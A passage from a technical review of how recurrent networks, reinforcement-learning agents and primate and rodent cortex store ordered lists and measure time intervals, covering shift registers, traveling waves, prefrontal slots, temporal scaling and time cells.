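On repeat copy, this convergence depended on the settings, although Karuvally and colleagues describe it as consistent. They tried eight combinations of network size, weight penalty and bias, with 20 random starts across the experiment. Only two of the eight gave a weight matrix of the rank that the register predicts, compared with 22 of 24 combinations on the other three tasks. Eight vectors of eight entries would fill all 64 dimensions of a 64-unit network, but one setting with a network of that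 size still reached 97% accuracy by compressing the list. In another example, with lists of 16 five-entry vectors, a network compressed the 80 binary values into about 63 dimensions, and the change of basis no longer made its activity readable.

How surprising is the hidden wave? Suppose a network is exactly linear, with recurrent weights $W$, readout $C$ and state $h$. The output due $k$ steps from now is

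$$z_k(t) = C\,W^k h(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_k(t+1) = C\,W^{k+1}h(t) = z_{k+1}(t) .$$

Any linear network that repeats a list is therefore a shift register when its state is described by its future outputs. The eigenvalue angles also follow from the task, because the output has to repeat every eight steps. It is more informative that training brought tanh networks with enough units close to this linear regime, with separate dimensions for each item.

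The hidden wave is also not a neural sequence, because each unit's activity mixes several stored items and the units don't fire briefly one after another. Sorting the units by peak time, as Orhan and Ma did, would not recover the places.

Learning the wave seems to make training easier. Early in training, an input's influence on later errors shrank exponentially with the number of steps between them. This decay nearly stopped once the largest eigenvalue reached magnitude 1, as expected if the network passes its contents along without loss.

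### Networks built to carry waves

A year earlier, Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023) had built the wave into a network's design in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*. In their wave-RNN, the units form several rings, called channels. Each unit receives input only from nearby positions, with the same weights at every position around the ring. Before training, these weights move activity one position per step, and outside input enters each ring at a single position. Training can then change all the weights.

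The comparison network was an ordinary RNN in which each unit starts out connected only to itself, so that activity stays in place. Both networks had to copy ten items, each from one of eight categories, after a delay. The wave-RNN, with 100 units in each of six channels, copied the list almost perfectly even after a delay of 480 steps, with a mean squared error of about $10^{-9}$. The comparison network performed poorly when the delay was longer than 10 steps, even with 625 units and far more weights.

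A wave that moves one position per step goes round a ring of 100 positions nearly five times in 480 steps. The items pass each position once per lap, so the wave's position can't indicate when to answer. The task signals this with a special symbol at the end of the delay.

In a second task, the networks had to add two marked numbers from a long series of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the two types of network had about 10,300 trainable parameters.

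| Length of series | Wave-RNN, error | Comparison network, error | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000004 | 0.00001 | 300 against 14,000 |
| 400 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 1,000 against 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.16 | 2,000 against never |

An error of 0.16 is about what a network would get by always outputting 1, the average sum. Waves did not help on every task. When the networks classified handwritten digits from one pixel at a time, the comparison network was slightly more accurate (98.5% against 97.6%), but the wave-RNN was more accurate when the pixels came in a scrambled order (96.7% against 92.5%).

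Keller and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Without the initial shift in the weights, the copying error at a delay of 30 steps rose from about $10^{-10}$ to $7 \times 10^{-4}$. Giving the comparison network the same initial shift reduced its error from $2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the starting weights account for much of the advantage. On the digit task, a wave-RNN reached 89% accuracy when only its readout was trained, so its built-in wave stored the pixels without any training of the recurrent weights.

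Some networks did learn waves, however. Networks with local connections and random starting weights had no waves at first but developed them during training on the digit task. Networks with the same local connections never developed waves if each unit started out connected only to itself. Fully connected networks that started with a shift had strong waves at first and slowly lost them. Local wiring therefore makes visible waves easier to learn and keep, but the starting weights still matter. *Traveling waves integrate spatial information through time* also reports that waves emerged in convolutional RNNs, where they combined information from different parts of an image.

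### Fixed slots in the prefrontal cortex

A network can also store each item in a fixed slot reserved for its rank in the list. *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two or three locations in turn, chosen from six on a ring, and after a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds they looked at the same locations in order. The experimenters imaged 5,325 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

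During the delay, the activity resembled a sum with one term for each rank:

$$\text{activity} \approx \sum_k \lambda_k\, Q_k\, p(\text{item}_k) .$$

Here $p$ is the item's position on a two-dimensional ring, $Q_k$ places that ring in the subspace for rank $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets its size, which was smaller for later ranks. The subspaces were nearly orthogonal, so a change to one item hardly affected the others. They overlapped most between neighbouring ranks, which could explain some of the monkeys' mistakes, since the monkeys mostly swapped neighbouring items. The three-item pattern was less clear in the second monkey.

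A slot here is a direction in the population's activity, not a separate group of neurons. Roughly a third of the neurons contributed to each rank, and many preferred different locations at different ranks.

A decoder that Xie and colleagues trained at one moment of the delay also worked at others, which is evidence against a wave that moves at every time step. A register that shifts only when a new item arrives remains possible, because it would also stay still during the delay. Their comparison between list lengths is a better test. In the three-place register, the first item is in place 2 after a two-item list and in place 1 after a three-item list, so a decoder trained on one length should read out the wrong item on the other. In the monkeys, decoders for the first two ranks transferred between lengths, as expected if the slots are fixed, though not in every area imaged.

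Unlike a register, where every item enters at the same place, fixed slots need a mechanism to send each new item to the right slot. In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a possible mechanism. They found oscillations in the frontal cortex that were selectively associated with the subspaces for particular ranks, and this association broke down on trials where the monkeys made errors. The contents of slots can also change after the list has ended. In *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that when monkeys sorted remembered sequences, activity within the subspaces predicted their behaviour on single trials.

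### How slots and waves are related

A register and a set of fixed slots can store the same list in the same number of dimensions. They differ in what has to move when the network repeats it:

| Moment | Register, places 1–3 | Place read | Fixed slots 1–3 | Slot read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List complete | A, B, C | – | A, B, C | – |
| First output | B, C, A | 3 | A, B, C | 1 |
| Second output | C, A, B | 3 | A, B, C | 2 |
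| Third output | A, B, C | 3 | A, B, C | 3 |

In the register, the contents move past a fixed readout, so an item's place shows how many steps remain until it is read. With fixed slots, the contents don't move and the network has to change which slot it reads, so an item's slot shows whether it came first, second or third in the list.

*A tale of two algorithms* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general theory, based on what it calls activity slots, and reports that RNNs learn such slots on many tasks. The slots are controllable, so a network can update its memory by changing its activity rather than its synapses. On this view, a shift register is a set of slots whose contents move to the next slot at every step. A network could also hold the contents in place during a delay and move them only when the task requires it.

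Slots defined relative to the present are useful for acting as well as for remembering. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) describes simultaneously active subspaces for an animal's present, its next step and later steps. Each time the animal takes a step, the contents of the next-step subspace must move into the subspace for the present, as in a register. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) studied RNNs trained to compare each object with one shown a fixed number of objects earlier, and found subspaces arranged by when an object appeared.

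The same training can produce either kind of memory. Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025), in *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained standard RNNs to recall lists in order. Some networks learned fixed slots, and others stored items in subspaces that changed over time. The networks with fixed slots still worked on lists of a new length, but the others made ordering errors.

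The three-place register suggests how such errors could arise. After a two-item list, it holds (–, A, B), so it outputs a blank first and A one step late. With a four-item list, D enters place 3 just as A returns there, and the two mix. In repeat copy, Karuvally and colleagues kept the list length fixed for each network, so a network could succeed at that task without handling other lengths.

### Learning an order that can be reused

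In all these tasks, the list is new on every trial, so the network has to store it in its activity. An order that stays the same can instead be stored in the weights as a schema, a general structure that the network can reuse with new items. *Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies how a schema develops, using a task that other researchers had given to rats. Sixteen odours formed four sequences of six, and the network had to predict whether each odour would bring a reward. Some odours were rewarded at one position and unrewarded at another, so the network also had to track its position in the sequence.

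They trained the RNNs by shaping, which means teaching the parts of a task before the whole:

1. The network learned which of 16 single odours were rewarded. It formed 16 separate stable fixed points, one for each odour.
2. It learned the sequences made from those odours. The fixed points shifted to form ordered paths, with six along each sequence, or 24 in all.
3. It learned five new problems in turn, each with the same structure but 16 new odours. Paths for sequences with similar reward patterns moved closer together until they shared an abstract path.

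Each new problem took fewer trials to learn than the one before. The distances between the network's states for different positions and sequences correlated above 0.9 with the corresponding distances in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex. The correlation was much lower in networks trained on the sequences without shaping.

At each fixed point, disturbances faded most slowly along the path to the next fixed point. The network can therefore be stable at each position and still be easy to push forwards. This suits the task because the network had to hold each prediction until the next odour came, after a random gap of 5 to 10 steps. Its position along the path shows how many odours have gone by, whereas a wave that moves at every step would show how much time has passed. New odours can be attached to the same path, so the network reuses the order but not the particular items.

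### Waves compared with a synfire chain

The shift register is wired much like a synfire chain whose end connects back to its start. The active group in a synfire chain mainly marks the time since activity began, whereas a shift register carries different contents on every trial. Once the list is complete, all the register's positions are occupied at once.

A full register can therefore be a poor clock. If all eight items on a list are identical, shifting them round the loop doesn't change the state, so no readout could distinguish one step from another. If the register holds only one item, that item's position shows how many steps ago it entered, until it has gone all the way round. The wave behaves much like a volley in a chain only in this special case.

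The links also differ in function. An all-or-none burst, like those in HVC, could pass on a yes-or-no feature but would erase a graded value. A register has to preserve whatever it receives, so the networks of Karuvally and colleagues could use nearly linear dynamics.

Briefly silencing one step would distinguish a chain from a register. It should stop a chain, but an eight-place register should lose only the item passing through that place, and the other seven should still come out on time. In a network with hidden waves, the experimenter would have to remove the activity pattern for one place, because silencing a few units would damage several items.

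## Producing and comparing intervals: networks trained to keep time

Most of the networks described so far had to remember an angle, a choice or a list. In an interval task, the network must measure a length of time, remember it, and then use it to respond at the right moment or to judge another interval. Its activity has to keep changing while it measures the interval and stay steady while it holds the result, all within a few seconds.

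### Measuring, storing and reproducing an interval

Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained RNNs of 256 units by backpropagation through time. Their model computes each unit's activation afresh every 20 ms, so any longer memory comes from the connections. A trial of their interval production task has three parts:

1. Two brief pulses mark the beginning and end of an interval $T$.
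2. A delay follows, which lasts anywhere from 600 to 1,600 ms.
3. A go signal arrives, and the network has to respond after a further time $T$.

The training intervals ranged from 400 to 1,400 ms. Bi and Zhou analysed only those from 600 to 1,200 ms, because the trained networks produced intervals that were too long near the bottom of the range and too short near the top.

After the first pulse, the network's state started from nearly the same point on every trial and followed nearly the same path until the second pulse arrived. The state had moved further along this path after a 1,200 ms interval than after a 600 ms one, so its position indicated the length of the interval. The paths overlapped because a network that starts in the same state and receives the same input must do the same thing, apart from noise. Training had to produce a standard starting point, despite a random wait before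 the first pulse, and a path on which different times had different states. People may also need a standard starting point, since an extra sound shortly before the first of two acoustic pulses impairs their estimate of the interval between them.

During the delay, the state slowed down. By the end, the states for different intervals lay along an almost straight curve, with 90% of its variance along the first principal component. Position on the curve changed linearly with $T$, and neighbouring paths kept their distance throughout the delay. Bi and Zhou describe this as an approximate line attractor, which is a continuous attractor with two ends. Given what Ságodi and colleagues found in 2024, it is probably a slow manifold with some drift along it. Most units simply became more or less active as $T$ increased, so the stored interval did not have dedicated units.

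The design of the experiment favoured both parts of this solution. The delay varied in length, which Orhan and Ma had found makes a stationary memory easier to read. Each unit also started with a self-connection of strength 1, which helps sustain activity, and random connections to other units, which encourage sequences.

After the go signal, the paths for different intervals had similar shapes, but the network moved along them at different speeds, which is called temporal scaling. Covering a path of length $L$ in time $T$ requires a speed of $L/T$, so the network has to move twice as fast for 600 ms as for 1,200 ms.

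### The scaling index

To measure how closely activity follows this pattern, Bi and Zhou used an index that Wang, Narain and colleagues (2018) had developed for recordings from monkeys in *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*. Stretch or compress every trial so that it runs from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, and let $u_T(s)$ be the activity at that fraction of the interval $T$. The index is the share of the variance that the average stretched pattern explains:

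$$\text{SI} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{T,s} |u_T(s) - \bar u(s)|^2}{\sum_{T,s} |u_T(s) - \bar u|^2} ,$$

where $\bar u(s)$ is the average over intervals at each fraction and $\bar u$ is the average over everything. Perfect scaling gives 1.

A unit can have a high scaling index without scaling. For seven intervals from 600 to 1,200 ms, a unit with a brief peak (standard deviation 50 ms) that always comes 500 ms after the start doesn't scale, and its index is about 0.2. A unit whose activity climbs at the same rate in every trial doesn't scale either, but its index is 0.84 because ramps look similar after stretching. To control for this, Wang and colleagues generated artificial data that matched the smoothness, end points, dimensionality and correlations of their recordings. The artificial data had lower indices than the recordings from frontal cortex.

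Bi and Zhou looked for the directions in state space along which activity scaled most closely with the interval $T$. Three of these directions formed a subspace with a scaling index of 0.98 that held about 40% of the variance. The average speed in this subspace was inversely proportional to $T$. In the same networks, activity during the measuring phase had a low scaling index, as expected if the path is cut short instead of stretched.

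Some of the remaining activity did not scale at all. Its average level changed linearly with $T$, so it may contain the signal that sets the speed.

Networks trained to compare two intervals behaved similarly. They measured the first interval, of length $T$, with a standard path and stored it on a slow curve. During the second interval, activity scaled with $T$, moving more slowly when $T was longer, until the state reached a critical point at time $T$. If the second interval was still running then, it had to be the longer one, so the network no longer needed to time it. After the critical point, the speed increased with $T$.

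### How a steady input can change the speed

A constant level of activity couldn't make other activity run faster if the network were linear. Stine and Jazayeri (2025) explain in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* that changing the size of the input to a linear system can't change its time constant while leaving the rest of its dynamics alone. The input changes where the state settles, but the eigenvalues depend only on the weights and the slopes of the activation functions, and those slopes are constant in a linear network.

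Wang and colleagues trained a nonlinear RNN to produce intervals set by the strength of a steady cue, and then explained its behaviour with a model of two units that inhibit each other. A brief pulse pushes the state past a saddle between two stable fixed points, and the interval is the time it takes to approach the second one. Near the saddle, if the weight of the inhibition is $w$ and both units have slope $g$, the difference $d$ between the units obeys

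$$\tau \frac{dd}{dt} = (wg - 1)\,d , \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\tau}{wg-1}\ln\frac{d_{\text{end}}}{d_{\text{start}}} .$$

A stronger input to both units drives them towards saturation, where the slope is shallower. With $\tau = 100$ ms and $wg = 1.5$, the difference between the units grows tenfold in about 460 ms. Lowering the slope by a sixth, to $wg = 1.25$, doubles this time to about 920 ms. The larger RNN worked in much the same way, and its units moved further towards saturation for longer intervals.

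An input can change the units' slopes, and potentially the network's speed, without saturating the units. This is possible in Bi and Zhou's networks, whose units use the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^x)$, because its slope $1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

### Several sequences in one network

Animals usually need to know what to do as well as when. Bi and Zhou therefore trained networks to respond at the right time and also at the right place, which the first pulse indicated. In these networks, the main direction in which activity changed with time was almost at right angles to the main direction in which it changed with location. To a good approximation, the activity was a sum,

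$$r(t,x) \approx \bar r + a(t) + b(x) ,$$

in which $a$ depends only on the elapsed time and $b$ only on the location $x$. Little of the variance came from interactions between the two. The same was true of elapsed time and choice in networks that had to report a decision at the right moment.

The units fired in sequence in every phase of all the timing tasks. To find the underlying wiring, Bi and Zhou sorted the units by preferred location as well as by peak time. Among units that preferred the same location, the average weight was positive from earlier to later units and negative in the reverse direction. Between units with different preferences, the weight onto units that peaked just afterwards fell as the locations grew further apart and eventually became negative. The network contained several parallel sequences that excited one another if their locations were similar and inhibited one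 another if they were far apart. In the decision task, the sequences for the two choices inhibited each other, as they did in the network that Rajan and colleagues fitted to mouse parietal cortex.

This wiring combines features of the two hand-built circuits. It pushes activity forwards along each sequence, like a synfire chain. Across the sequences, excitation between neighbours and inhibition at a distance keep the active location in place, much as a ring attractor holds a bump.

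This pattern of connections differs from a pure synfire chain, though. A pure chain has distinct groups of units and no connections that inhibit the units just behind the active ones, whereas the pattern here includes such inhibition and appears only after averaging over many weights. The same weight matrix also serves every phase of a trial, so it has to support a sequence of fixed speed while the network measures an interval and one of variable speed while it reproduces the interval. As in Orhan and Ma's networks, the averages show that forward connections exist but not how much of the movement they cause. A stronger test would be to weaken the forward connections and measure the change in speed.

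### Time signals in tasks that do not need them

Neural activity also varies strongly with time in tasks that don't require the animal to keep time. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, which introduced a way to separate the effects of stimulus, decision and time. One of their datasets contained recordings from 832 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. In this and three other datasets, activity that changed during the trial but was the same for every stimulus and decision made up 65% to 90% of the signal variance. Bi and Zhou cite more than 75% for some tasks of this kind.

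Such activity is not necessarily a clock. Kobak and colleagues point out that many neurons may fire more during certain parts of a trial, such as when a stimulus appears. They also suggest that breathing, pupil size and body movements could follow the rhythm of the task.

Bi and Zhou trained networks on tasks without a timing requirement to see what else could produce a large share. Having to keep time raised the share, as expected, but even their timing networks stayed below 75%. Four other factors also raised it:

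- **More complicated tasks.** The share was larger when the network had to compare the remembered stimulus with a second one than when it only had to report it.
- **Overlapping inputs.** Broader tuning in the simulated sensory neurons made the responses to different stimuli more alike.
- **Other training.** Networks that also learned a timing task had stronger time signals in the task that didn't need them.
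- **A predictable delay.** Fixed delays gave stronger time signals than variable ones.

Overlapping inputs increase time's share of the variance partly by reducing the variance due to location. Suppose time contributes a variance of 1 and location a variance of 3, so that time accounts for 25% of the total. If broader tuning halves the differences between locations, their variance falls to 0.75 and time's share rises to 57%, although the time signal has not changed.

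A predictable delay lets a network prepare for the next stimulus. In one experiment, Bi and Zhou added feedback that made the sensory neurons more sensitive, with a small penalty for using it. After training, the feedback stayed low for most of the delay and rose shortly before the next stimulus. This time signal emerged because raising the feedback only when it was useful kept the penalty low.

Monkeys seem to anticipate as well. When experimenters changed the length of the delay in the vibration task, the monkeys' neural activity stretched or shrank to match. Bi and Zhou take this as a sign that the monkeys had learned the delay and were expecting its end. They predict that activity in animals new to the task would instead follow a standard path, cut off at different points, and that the scaling would develop with practice.

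### Two ways to cue the same two intervals

A network can produce two intervals without running one sequence at two speeds. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022) distinguish three codes for time in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*. Let $x_S(t)$ be a unit's activity during a 3-second interval and $x_L(t)$ its activity during a 6-second interval.

| Code | Relation between the two intervals | When a unit that peaks at 2 s in the long interval peaks in the short one |
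|---|---|---|
| Scaled | $x_S(t) = x_L(2t)$ | 1 s |
| Absolute | $x_S(t) = x_L(t)$ up to 3 s | 2 s |
| Stimulus-specific | No fixed relation | At an unrelated time, or not at all |

Under an absolute code, activity during a long interval starts the same way as during a short one, and then further units become active. Bi and Zhou's networks used this code while measuring an interval.

Zhou and colleagues trained networks of 200 units, 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory, to produce the same output in two tasks. The output had to start rising halfway through the interval and peak at 3 or 6 seconds. In one task, a steady cue lasted for the whole trial, with a strength of 0.75 for the short interval and 0.25 for the long one. In the other, one of two inputs came on for half a second. They trained 20 networks on each task, and those with the steady cue learned in fewer trials.

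When tested on new inputs, networks given a steady cue of intermediate strength produced an intermediate interval, whereas networks given a mixture of the two brief cues produced an interval close to either 3 or 6 seconds. Zhou and colleagues call this second pattern categorical timing. When the mixture was nearly even, the same network could produce either interval from one trial to the next.

The units had also learned different codes. To classify a unit, the team allowed its activity to follow an absolute code up to some breakpoint $b$ and a scaled code afterwards. Activity at time $t > b$ in the short interval is then compared with activity in the long interval at

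$$b + \frac{6-b}{3-b}\,(t-b) .$$

With $b = 1$ s, for example, 2 seconds into the short interval corresponds to 3.5 seconds into the long one. If the best breakpoint gave a correlation below 0.5, they counted the unit as stimulus-specific. They classified the rest as absolute or scaled based on how late the breakpoint came and how much of the unit's change in activity came before it. More than half the units were scaled in networks with a steady cue, while more than half were stimulus-specific in networks with two brief cues. Both kinds of network contained units of all three types.

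The output was a ramp, but relatively few units ramped. Most fired in sequence, and when Zhou and colleagues sorted them separately for each interval, the sequences in the two kinds of network looked alike. They saw the difference only when they sorted the units by their order in one interval and plotted their activity in the other.

A control experiment confirmed that the duration of the cue matters. When the cue's strength still signalled the interval but the cue was brief, the networks generalised more categorically. Wang and colleagues had found that temporal scaling survived a brief cue in their RNN, but that network learned a range of intervals, while the networks here learned only two. The range may explain the difference, because a network that learns only two intervals does not need to represent the values between them. Bi and Zhou's networks also received no lasting cue after the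 second pulse, and they scaled their activity by storing $T$ on a continuous curve.

Separate sequences had an advantage when the networks were noisy. Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of network with a noise level of 0.45 and tested them at levels from 0.1 to 0.8. The networks with two brief cues had smaller errors, and the timing of their responses varied less. Fewer than 10% of trials failed outright in either task. The team suggests that each separate sequence pulls nearby states towards it. A network that can run at any intermediate speed may lack this correction, because nothing returns a slightly wrong speed to the trained one. This is a plausible explanation of the trade-off, but the two kinds of network also differed in their wiring, with more connections after training with a steady cue and stronger ones after training with brief cues.

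Deleting every connection between excitatory units only slightly affected performance in either task, whereas it would immediately stop activity in a synfire chain. Deleting the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units caused the largest errors. In the networks with a steady cue, removing inhibitory units with a scaled code also did more harm than removing any other type of unit. Inhibition therefore seems largely responsible for moving activity along, as it is in the symmetric model of the songbird's HVC.

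### Counting cycles or following a ramp

A task can also leave open how the network keeps time. In a September 2025 preprint, *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, Jarne, Yoon and colleagues trained RNNs of 100 tanh units to wait for a delay after a pulse and then report whether the pulse was positive or negative, with no cue to respond. In some versions, the strength of the pulse or the gap between two pulses set the length of the delay. In others, the network had to add up a noisy input before deciding. They trained ten networks for each task and each type of starting weights.

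Training networks on the same delayed decision task produced two solutions, which performed about equally well. In the slightly more common one, activity oscillated during the delay, and the number of cycles indicated how much time had passed. In the other, which Jarne and colleagues call integration, activity gradually rose or decayed, and its level indicated the time.

The eigenvalues of the recurrent weights showed which solution a network had learned, because the dominant ones were real in networks that ramped or decayed and complex in those that oscillated. In a network that advances in discrete steps, a complex pair with magnitude $\rho$ and angle $\omega$ produces activity of the form

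$$\rho^{\,t}\cos(\omega t) ,$$

with a period of $2\pi/\omega$ steps. If $\rho$ were exactly 1, every cycle would repeat the last, and no readout could count them. With a period of 20 steps and $\rho = 1.01$, each cycle is 22% larger than the one before, so its size shows which cycle it is. (This holds only while activity is small enough for tanh to be nearly linear.) After the response, activity settled at a fixed point, unlike in the limit-cycle networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues, which kept going.

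Orthogonal starting weight matrices, whose eigenvalues all have magnitude 1 and are mostly complex, made oscillation more likely. Networks trained with fixed delays also tended to oscillate, while those trained with variable delays tended to integrate. This resembles Orhan and Ma's division between sequences and persistent activity.

Jarne and colleagues associate oscillation with precise timing and integration with gathering evidence, but their networks that had to add up a noisy input consistently oscillated. The finding that networks can solve the same task with either mechanism is better supported than any rule about which task produces which mechanism.

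Neither solution relied on specialised timing units. Removing a single unit usually ruined the output, and for more than 90% of units it raised the error above the largest seen in well-trained networks. A brain could hardly function if it were this fragile, and HVC recovered within days after experimenters cut it in half.

### Comparison with monkey frontal cortex

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, monkeys produced intervals of 800 or 1,500 ms by moving their eyes or pressing a button. The colour of a spot that stayed on the screen throughout the trial showed which interval to produce. The experimenters recorded 416 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, and silencing this area with muscimol made the monkeys' timing worse.

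Only 11% of the neurons ramped linearly. The rest had more complicated activity patterns, many of which stretched or shrank with the interval. The first two principal components had scaling indices of 0.91 and 0.97 and together held nearly 40% of the variance, but the third had an index of 0.20. In the subspace that scaled best, the speed of the neural activity was inversely proportional to the interval produced ($R^2 = 0.87$). This held both between cues and for chance variation among trials with the same cue.

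| System | What indicates the interval | What changes with the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey frontal cortex (Wang and colleagues) | A colour shown throughout | Speed along a shared path |
| Bi and Zhou, measuring | The second pulse | Where a shared path stops |
| Bi and Zhou, reproducing | A stored value | Speed along a shared path |
| Zhou and colleagues, steady cue | Strength of the cue | Mostly the speed of a sequence |
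| Zhou and colleagues, brief cues | Which cue appeared | Mostly which sequence runs |
| Jarne and colleagues | Strength or spacing of pulses | The number of cycles or the level of a ramp |

The monkeys' activity is most like that of Bi and Zhou's networks during interval reproduction and that of Zhou and colleagues' networks with a steady cue. The similarity to Zhou and colleagues' networks is expected, since the monkeys also had a cue throughout the trial. For the same reason, one can't tell from the recordings whether frontal cortex always scales its activity. Training animals with two brief cues would be more informative. Zhou and colleagues propose using two odours, and predict that a mixture would make the animal choose one of the learned intervals.

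The match with Bi and Zhou's figures is less meaningful than it looks. In both networks and monkeys, about 40% of the variance lies in directions that scale closely, but the three network directions were chosen for their scaling, while the two monkey directions were chosen for their variance. In both cases, more than half of the variance lies in other directions.

The activity that doesn't scale is better evidence for a shared mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' RNN, the cue sets a steady level of activity along one set of directions, and this level controls how fast activity changes along another. If the monkeys use the same mechanism, their neural activity should have a component whose average level predicts the interval, and the experimenters found one. Neurons in the part of the thalamus that projects to this area scaled much less than those in the cortex. Stine and Jazayeri describe the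 thalamic neurons' main signal as steady activity whose level depends on the cue, as expected of a signal that controls speed.

Neural sequences in rats also scale with the interval. *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time* (2024) reports sequences in the medial prefrontal cortex that remained stable for weeks and changed speed as the interval changed from trial to trial. The rats' errors came mainly from sequences that ended too early. Brains also mix codes, as Zhou and colleagues' networks do. *Medium Spiny Neurons Mediate Timing Perception in Coordination with Prefrontal Neurons* (2025) distinguishes "absolute coding" from "scalar coding" neurons in monkeys that judged and estimated durations.

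Scaling doesn't extend to every kind of timing. When monkeys tap to a regular beat, activity in the medial premotor cortex moves round a circle at a constant speed, and the radius of the circle depends on the tempo, so doubling the radius doubles the time per lap. Bi and Zhou found no such code in their networks, even after training them on intervals of up to 2,400 ms, and accept that their model does not explain rhythm. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) lists cyclic activity and temporal scaling as separate ways for cortex to represent time.

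## Time cells in reinforcement-learning agents and state space models

The networks described so far were trained to match correct outputs, and most had no more than a few hundred units. A reinforcement-learning agent receives only a reward, often long after the actions that earned it, and must learn by trial and error what to do and when. State space models are recurrent models with a linear state update, which makes them fast enough to train at large sizes. Both have developed activity resembling that of time cells, neurons that fire at a particular moment after an event and are best known from the hippocampus.

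### Counting up and down

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. A cue flashed on a simulated screen, and a second cue followed 10 to 100 frames later (167 to 1,667 ms). The agent then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. Each action shifted the gaze slightly. An image-processing network fed a layer of 128 units, either an LSTM or a feedforward layer with no memory.

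The LSTM agent was almost perfectly accurate, even for intervals it had not trained on. The first principal component of its activity rose until the second cue, then fell back to its starting level over an equal time. The agent seems to have counted up and then down. In Bi and Zhou's networks, activity followed the same path at different speeds, but those networks first had to store the interval through a delay. In the LSTM agent's task, the waiting period began as soon as the measuring period ended, so one counter that reversed direction was enough.

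The agent learned just as well when the experimenters froze the LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the agent. More surprisingly, the feedforward agent also learned the task, although more slowly and less precisely.

### Using the world as a clock

The feedforward agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the first cue, its gaze followed a fixed path across the screen. When the second cue appeared, its gaze left that path and followed another one to the target. Both the distance it had travelled by then and the path it took to the target depended on the interval between the cues.

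This works because the gaze position determines what the agent sees, and what it sees determines its next movement. If $g_t$ is the gaze position at frame $t$, $o(g)$ the image seen from there and $\pi$ the trained network, then

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \pi\big(o(g_t)\big) .$$

This has the form of an RNN's update, except that the state is a position on the screen. If the gaze moves one pixel per frame at 60 frames per second, it travels 60 pixels in one second. The path must not cross itself, or two different times would share the same position. A bump that circles a ring has the same problem because it returns to earlier positions.

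Deverett and colleagues call this strategy autostigmergy, after the way some animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings. They note that rats trained to time an interval have also developed stereotyped movements that fill it. An experimenter could distinguish the two timing mechanisms by moving the agent's gaze further along its path during the interval. This should make the feedforward agent respond as if more time had passed, but it should not affect the LSTM's counter.

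Later studies used tasks that prevent an agent from timing intervals through its own actions, or make it easier to detect when it does. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) had an agent watch a video and mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame. Its actions had no effect on the next frame, so it couldn't use them as a clock. The agent's 256 LSTM units learned to oscillate. For a four-frame interval, the first principal component repeated every four frames and explained 56% of the variance, and the units with the strongest influence on the "mark" action had large oscillations with the same period.

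The trained agent also timed the intervals perfectly on a blank video, though the intervals were very short. Agents trained on a blank video failed to learn, as did agents trained on randomly ordered frames. With constant input, an untrained network's activity may stop changing, which would make successive frames indistinguishable, but this can't explain the failure with random frames.

The *Chronocooked* benchmark (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, August 2026) covers longer intervals. Agents in a small grid world put an onion in an oven, waited 4 to 24 steps and delivered the soup. The oven didn't show when the soup was ready. Checking early carried no penalty, so an agent could succeed by checking constantly instead of timing the wait.

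The feedforward agent did roughly that. Recurrent agents with 125 or 256 memory units waited before they began checking, and waited longer for longer cooking times. They also moved in many different ways while waiting, which suggests that they were not relying on one fixed routine. This evidence is indirect, because an agent could have several routines. When taking the soup too early or too late reduced the reward, the feedforward agent could still time the interval if the task allowed some leeway, and one run succeeded with no leeway. The agent probably used its own position as a clock, since little else in its view changed as the soup cooked.

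### Time cells in agents that need not keep time

None of this shows that an agent needs time cells. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared tasks with different demands. In one, the agent saw two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, and reported which was longer. In another, it saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited 40 steps and then chose the opposite side. A third version always rewarded the left side, so the agent had nothing to remember. The researchers trained 50 agents on each task, each with 128 LSTM units.

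Time cells appeared in all three tasks. Of the 6,400 units in the agents that compared durations, 5,889 (92%) carried significant information about the stimulus and elapsed time together. These agents also had many ramping cells, whose activity rises or falls steadily. When a task required the agent to remember the stimulus's side, left and right stimuli produced different firing orders, and a decoder could identify the stimulus throughout the delay. When it didn't, the two sequences were nearly identical and the decoder's accuracy fell to chance.

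Almost every unit in the untrained networks also counted as a time cell, because of the test Lin and colleagues took from neuroscience. The test compares a unit's average activity with shuffled versions in which each trial is shifted by a random number of steps. Averaging the shifted trials flattens the result, so any unit with a reproducible but uneven time course can pass, even if its activity only fades along a curve. The untrained networks had no ramping cells, so ramping cells are better evidence of learning than time cells are.

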